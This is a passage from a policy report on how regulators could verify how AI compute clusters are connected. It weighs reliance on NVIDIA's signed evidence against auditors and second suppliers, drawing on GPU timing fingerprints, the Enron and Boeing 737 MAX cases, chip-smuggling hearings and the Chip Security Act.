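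The prototype's main weakness is that the operator controls it. The monitor is software on the operator's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". They also require the operator to attest that the monitor covers every link between servers, which is in effect a complete map of the topology. The limit can therefore restrict what an operator does over known links, but it can't show that no other links exist. It also doesn't prevent training that stays within a group of GPUs and never crosses a limited link.

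Stronger versions of the scheme would move the measurement off the operator's servers. The regulator's own taps could count the bytes, or the scheme could use DPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit each tray's bandwidth. In a Vera Rubin rack the DPU is an NVIDIA BlueField, so using it would make it harder for the operator to interfere but would also make the scheme depend on NVIDIA again.

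### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Taps give evidence about cables, but a regulator also needs to know which GPUs are attached to them. NVIDIA's certificates normally provide this information. In a June preprint, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) try to obtain it without any manufacturer's key. They consider a customer who rents a GPU and wants to know whether it is the model on the invoice, the same chip as last week, and where the provider says it is.

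A GPU contains many small processing units called streaming multiprocessors. Their positions on the chip differ, so some take slightly longer than others to read a given part of memory. Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that times these reads and builds a map of the delays. An ordinary customer can run it without special access. A second program summarizes the results and hashes them into a small certificate, which anyone can check without a GPU.

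In the term "topology certificate", "topology" means the layout inside one chip. The certificate doesn't record the cables, switches or other GPUs around that chip. It could help a regulator identify individual GPUs in a cluster, but not determine how they are connected.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented NVIDIA GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. They ran the RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and mapped it about once a minute. The median variation in a processing unit's timing was 0.09 clock cycles, and every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. The program also detected differences between designs. The B200 has two pieces of silicon in one package, and its 148 processing units fell into two groups of 74. Reading memory across the gap took 30 cycles longer.

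The evidence that the method can recognise an individual chip is weaker. The program told the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000 with 100 percent accuracy, but these products have different numbers of processing units, so counting the units would also have separated them. A regulator inspecting a rack of 72 supposedly identical Rubin GPUs would need to tell apart chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay didn't test two GPUs of the same model, and rely on earlier research to suggest that the method could distinguish them.

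They estimated location from the time that signals took to travel between the GPU's host computer and measuring stations at known places. Signals in fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a round trip of t seconds puts the host within

½ × t × ⅔ × 300,000 kilometres

of the station. For the B200, the nearest station measured 0.79 milliseconds, or at most 79 kilometres. Of the 169 stations that responded, one reported a physically impossible time, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The V100's position was less precise, within 270 kilometres. A dishonest host can add delay but can't make signals travel faster, so a short time is good evidence that the host is nearby, while a long one doesn't show that it is far away. Even a radius of 44 kilometres can't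 distinguish two racks in a building, or two data centres in a city.

A regulator could record a GPU's timing map when it enrols the GPU's signing key, and repeat the measurement at later inspections. If the method can distinguish chips of the same model, someone who stole NVIDIA's keys would also have to imitate the original chip's timing. The regulator would need to run the program itself, because the hashes show that nobody changed the results afterwards, but not which GPU produced them.

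The check would still depend partly on NVIDIA. The program runs on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, and takes the clock readings and the numbers of the processing units from the chip. Alpay and Alpay say that their certificate doesn't prove what firmware a GPU is running.

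## Whether one supplier is easier to hold accountable

Other companies' switches, second certificates and network taps reduce a regulator's reliance on NVIDIA, but they cost money and give the regulator more organisations to supervise. A regulator could instead accept that most of its evidence will come from NVIDIA and concentrate on supervising NVIDIA well. Nobody seems to have published a full defence of this approach for topology evidence, so any case for it has to rest on how the equipment works and how governments supervise other powerful companies.

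### What a regulator gains from one supplier

With a single supplier, a government has one company to license, inspect and punish. It could attach conditions to NVIDIA's export licences, place inspectors where NVIDIA signs firmware, and fine the company if its devices gave false evidence. NVIDIA can also put pressure on its customers in a way most regulators can't, by refusing to sell to them. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company's general counsel put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed for possible smuggling of NVIDIA chips to China, and it has denied wrongdoing. A switch company's threat to stop selling would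 matter less, since the customer could buy switches elsewhere.

Whether the threat of punishment keeps NVIDIA itself honest depends on more than the size of the fine. Economists have used versions of the following condition since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A company loses by cheating, on average, if

q × c × F > G

where q is the chance that someone discovers the cheating, c the chance that the government then imposes the penalty, F the penalty and G the gain. Suppose false evidence would earn a supplier 2 billion dollars and the penalty is 20 billion. If the government always imposes the penalty, any chance of discovery above 10 percent makes cheating unprofitable. If it does so only one time in four, the chance of discovery has to exceed 40 percent.

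Concentration probably helps with F, because one rich company is responsible for everything. But it lowers q, because no other supplier's records can contradict NVIDIA's, and it may lower c, because a country that depends on NVIDIA would hurt itself by shutting the company down. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that NVIDIA lost roughly a trillion dollars of market value in the days after Huang resigned that month over a personal scandal. The board had said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, after President Trump lobbied the directors. That dispute was about an executive rather than false evidence, but a government considering a severe penalty for NVIDIA would face similar pressure from investors.

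A single set of keys and reference values also simplifies the regulator's work. Its staff learn one company's formats, follow one release schedule and know whom to call when a key leaks. With more suppliers, they must do this for each one, and may do it less carefully for the smaller ones. The risk of a single set is that one stolen key or one wrong value can affect every device at once.

The regulator also has no good response if it loses confidence in that single source. In 2017, Google announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers of website certificates, after finding that the company had issued some improperly. Websites replaced their certificates, and Chrome finished the change in 2018. But the owner of an NVIDIA rack can't ask another company to certify that NVIDIA made the rack's chips. A regulator that rejected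 NVIDIA's root would therefore lose nearly all its signed evidence until someone re-enrolled the devices, which would give it a strong reason to put off rejecting it.

If one company supplies both the network cards and the switches, the regulator doesn't have to decide which company's record is wrong. A site with 40,000 GPUs in full Vera Rubin racks has about 80,000 ConnectX-9 cards. If other companies' switches disagreed with NVIDIA's cards about one link in 10,000 because of ordinary bugs, each inspection would produce eight disputes, and each company could blame the other. With NVIDIA equipment at both ends, the same bug might produce two matching records and no dispute. The regulator would have eight fewer disputes to investigate, but could miss one that involved a hidden rack.

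The best technical argument for concentration is that it could simplify binding, which is how a verifier establishes that separate devices belong to one system. A company that designs the GPU, the switch and the link between them can decide what each device signs about its neighbours without waiting for an industry standard. Buyers already see a similar trade-off in performance. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s AI networking moat is real* (2026) attributes NVIDIA's lead in AI networking to the close integration of its chips, switches, software and racks, but argues that this integration also gives customers reason to worry about dependence. A regulator would have reason to worry about dependence too, because a mistake in NVIDIA's binding design would affect both ends of every link.

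### Auditors who also sold consulting

Accounting has long dealt with auditors who earn money from the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in related companies. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the board had failed to ensure Andersen's independence because it let the firm do internal auditing and consulting as well as the outside audit.

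Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the same month. Section 201 prohibits an accounting firm from providing certain services to a public company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, internal audit, management functions and legal services. The company's audit committee must approve other services, including tax work, in advance. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules, bases them on three principles: an auditor can't act as the client's management, audit its own work or argue the client's case.

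In a cluster inspection, the operator's declared topology is like a company's accounts, and NVIDIA's signed evidence is like the audit. NVIDIA's GPU sales are like the auditor's consulting fees, though they make up a far larger share of its business than consulting did for most auditors. Whenever NVIDIA published the reference values for firmware it had written, it would be checking its own work and would fail that test of independence. If a regulator applied section 201 strictly, no company could both supply a cluster's network and attest to how it is connected.

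Researchers seriously disagree about how much good the ban did. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for other services were more likely to manage their reported earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Law professor Roberta Romano's review of the research, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), concluded that most of it did not support the ban. So the accounting evidence doesn't show that a commercial interest usually biases a witness.

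The act's other main reform, the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, may be more relevant. The board registers auditors, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. In 2023, its staff found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These firms were already subject to section 201. A regulator that banned conflicts of interest but did not inspect the evidence would probably have missed most of these failures.

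Andersen's collapse also left only four very large accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade taxes, the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and changes to the business. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. If the government hesitated to prosecute one of four accounting firms, it would have more reason to hesitate to prosecute the only supplier of a country's evidence of how its GPUs are connected.

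The comparison with auditing fails in two ways. A company can change its auditor without changing its products, but only NVIDIA can put a manufacturer's key into an NVIDIA chip. Auditors also judge each client separately, so they can quietly favour one of them, whereas NVIDIA's firmware is the same for every customer, and a change made to help one operator would also be present in many other data centres. A favour to a single customer is therefore less likely than it was at Andersen, but NVIDIA still has an interest in letting all its customers build larger clusters.

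### A manufacturer that checked its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft as safe, can authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

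The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the longest inquiry, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. The staff described the authorised employees' position as "conflicted representation". In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

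The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later pointed out that a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 authorised Boeing employees.

But a special committee that advised the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA could not do without it, since manufacturers have expertise that a government agency would struggle to match. Congress seems to have accepted part of this argument. Its December 2020 reform kept delegation, but gave the FAA a say in who does the work and prohibited companies from interfering with those people.

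Boeing was a single company with a clear legal duty, and the FAA could license, inspect and punish it. The FAA still failed to ask about MCAS because it relied on Boeing to describe how important the program was. A regulator of AI clusters that relies on NVIDIA to explain which measurements matter could miss a hidden port in the same way.

Concentration made it easier to assign blame after the crashes. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay 2.5 billion dollars in penalties and compensation. But a jury acquitted the only employee whom prosecutors charged, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the government's request. Regulators in other countries came to rely less on the FAA's judgement. The European regulator, for example, did its own assessment before letting the aircraft fly again.

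The aviation comparison also has limits. The FAA gave Boeing's employees legal authority, while NVIDIA would supply evidence to a regulator that still made the decision. Boeing was also reporting on its own product, whereas NVIDIA would report on a customer's cluster and might have no wish to protect that customer. The largest difference favours aviation, where a crash is public and investigators can recover the flight recorders. A rack left out of a declaration may cause no visible harm for years, and possibly nobody would ever trace the harm back to it.

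### Who can hold NVIDIA to account

As an American company, NVIDIA is accountable to its shareholders, American courts, Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. None of them is responsible for checking whether NVIDIA's devices report a cluster's topology correctly. A foreign regulator could threaten to close its country's market to NVIDIA, but might struggle to obtain the company's source code or question its engineers.

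The smuggling inquiries are a useful test because American export law already places duties on NVIDIA and the government has ample power to enforce them. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled computers containing NVIDIA's chips into China, and said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports that he described the supply chain as vast and complicated, with several sources of leakage. One company designed every chip, but that did little to settle who was responsible for diverting them. A hidden link between two racks would raise the same difficulty, since NVIDIA could reasonably answer that the customer had installed the cable.

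Lawmakers from both parties rejected much of this defence. In March, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren had disputed NVIDIA's claim that it was unaware of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, heard from NVIDIA's general counsel in December and then said the company's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip maker. NVIDIA says it has followed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them.

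The episode also shows how entangled a regulator and a dominant supplier can become. Lau and colleagues summarise a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* reports that lawmakers also asked Huang about a $25 million contribution to President Trump's White House ballroom and its timing relative to the approval of chip sales to China. Neither report establishes that anyone traded a favour, but a regulator that relied entirely on NVIDIA's evidence would have to consider whether such ties could affect it.

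Personal ties can also affect accountability. The Korea Times reports that Huang did not tell NVIDIA's board or the government about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had shared no confidential information with her.

NVIDIA has responded mainly by strengthening its own controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". These people may improve NVIDIA's conduct, but NVIDIA appoints and pays them, so they don't give a regulator independent evidence. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be entrusted with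 such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### China's questions about the H20

China raised a different doubt about NVIDIA's accountability, namely whether the US government could use the company's chips against their owners. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents, but its public notice contained no technical evidence of a backdoor.

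NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He argued that a built-in control that the owner can't remove is a permanent flaw for attackers to find. His main example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found weaknesses in it. He accepted features such as finding a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls.

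This distinction creates a problem for a topology witness. A dishonest operator will turn off the reporting if that is possible, but a feature that operators can't turn off begins to resemble what Reber opposed. However, a network switch could sign a list of its occupied ports without accepting any outside command to close them. The reporting feature would not be a kill switch, though it could still leak information or contain a bug.

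Reber's warning about single points of control also applies if NVIDIA holds all the keys used to verify a cluster. His denial may well be true, but a Chinese official could not test it without access to the design. A regulator in Europe or India would have the same problem if it asked NVIDIA to confirm that no American order had altered a switch's firmware.

### From optional software to a condition of sale

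NVIDIA introduced its fleet-monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional product in December 2025. An open-source program on each server collects data without changing settings and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to check that components are genuine and correctly configured.

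On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first session with lawmakers, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to install the software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA will inspect some sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA has not disclosed a deadline or a penalty for refusing.

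This supports the argument for concentration, because within days of deciding to act, one supplier could impose a worldwide condition that governments had debated for 18 months. But the data goes to NVIDIA first, the program runs on the operator's own servers, and NVIDIA decides which customers must use it. The tool also covers mainly a chip's identity, location and condition. NVIDIA's original announcement mentioned monitoring the health of interconnects, which could help a regulator notice an active link but would not provide a signed map of what each link joins.

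### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location checking a legal duty. A Senate version gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms to verify their location. In July 2025 a marked-up draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), appears to have extended this deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording matters to manufacturers because software or an inspector's visit might satisfy it without new circuits in the chip.

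The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The bill would require chipmakers to report credible information that someone had diverted their chips, and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million through 2031 carrying out the bill, if Congress provides the money.

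By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, along with two other measures on chips. The Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording at the start of December, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final act. The bill was not yet law on 3 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance as high as 65 percent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

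NVIDIA's position on mandatory features has been hard to establish. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him they could comply. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. By the end of November the company was signalling that it might support government limits on exports to American adversaries, a shift that The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls notable.

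If Foster's account is accurate, Congress spent months debating whether something was possible while the company best placed to know gave its answer only in private. This is the same problem as the FAA's. A second supplier could help a regulator even if it never supplied a switch, because its engineers could tell the regulator whether NVIDIA's technical objections were sound.

The bill would reveal little about how chips are connected. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, all of which establish where a chip is. An operator with 30,000 GPUs in one building would report the same location whether it ran them as one cluster or two. The bill also wouldn't let anyone disable a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Depending on the details, this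 could resemble the adjustable cap on cluster size described earlier, and it would give whoever controlled the licences great power over the chips' owners.

### Competition law and the second supplier

Competition authorities have other aims, but their decisions affect whether a regulator can get evidence from a second supplier. When NVIDIA bought Mellanox, the European Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2019. China's market regulator approved it in April 2020 on condition that NVIDIA didn't force customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment together, supplied both on fair terms, and kept them compatible with other companies' products. These conditions protect buyers who want to use NVIDIA GPUs with another company's switches, which gives a regulator a second supplier.

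The Chinese regulator began investigating NVIDIA's compliance in December 2024 and announced in September 2025 that it had provisionally found a violation of competition law. That November, after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. Whether the regulator has formally closed the NVIDIA case is unconfirmed. The timing of these steps suggests that trade policy influenced them, so they are weak evidence about whether NVIDIA broke its promises.

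In 2024, the press reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether NVIDIA penalised customers who also bought from its rivals. NVIDIA said it had received no subpoena. French officials searched the company's offices in 2023, and by late 2024 the European Commission was asking other companies about bundled sales. Whether these inquiries are still active is unconfirmed. Even a successful case might only make NVIDIA sell its products separately, and it wouldn't require any switch company to sign records of its connections.

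### Three arrangements compared

The table compares three ways of organising the evidence, assuming that the devices sign for their connections, which most don't yet do. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Arrangement | Assurance | Cost | Clarity of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA alone | Fairly good against a dishonest operator, poor against an error, theft or secret order at NVIDIA | Lowest | Clear if someone discovers false evidence, but few people are in a position to discover it |
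| NVIDIA with an outside auditor | Better against careless mistakes and weak protection of keys, limited against faults the auditor can't see | Moderate | Fairly clear if the law states what the auditor must check |
| Several suppliers | Best for links between racks, little help inside an NVL72 rack | Highest | Often disputed at first, but the records show which link to inspect |

An auditor would be most useful if it could examine what outsiders can't. It could watch NVIDIA create and store its root keys, and it could carry out the firmware rebuilds and cable tests described earlier. As an illustration, forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year. That is roughly ten times the yearly average in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for location checks, but small next to the price of a large cluster.

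The terms of the auditor's appointment would matter more than the size of its team. Both regimes examined earlier let a company pay the people who checked it. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, pay it from a levy on chip sales, and bar it from selling other services to NVIDIA or to large cluster owners. The regulator should also test some of the auditor's work, as the accounting board does. The auditor would still need protection from the government that can compel NVIDIA, so a foreign regulator might insist on sending its own staff or using a team from several countries.

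Using several suppliers costs more because the operator may have to give up a package discount, and the regulator has to maintain several verifiers and investigate discrepancies. If a cluster already has Arista or Cisco switches, the operator has already paid much of its share, and the regulator would mainly be paying to collect and compare the records. Replacing working NVIDIA switches only to gain a second source of evidence would be much harder to justify.

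A regulator could use different arrangements for different parts of a cluster, relying on an auditor for the NVLink equipment inside each rack and on another company's switches for the links between racks.
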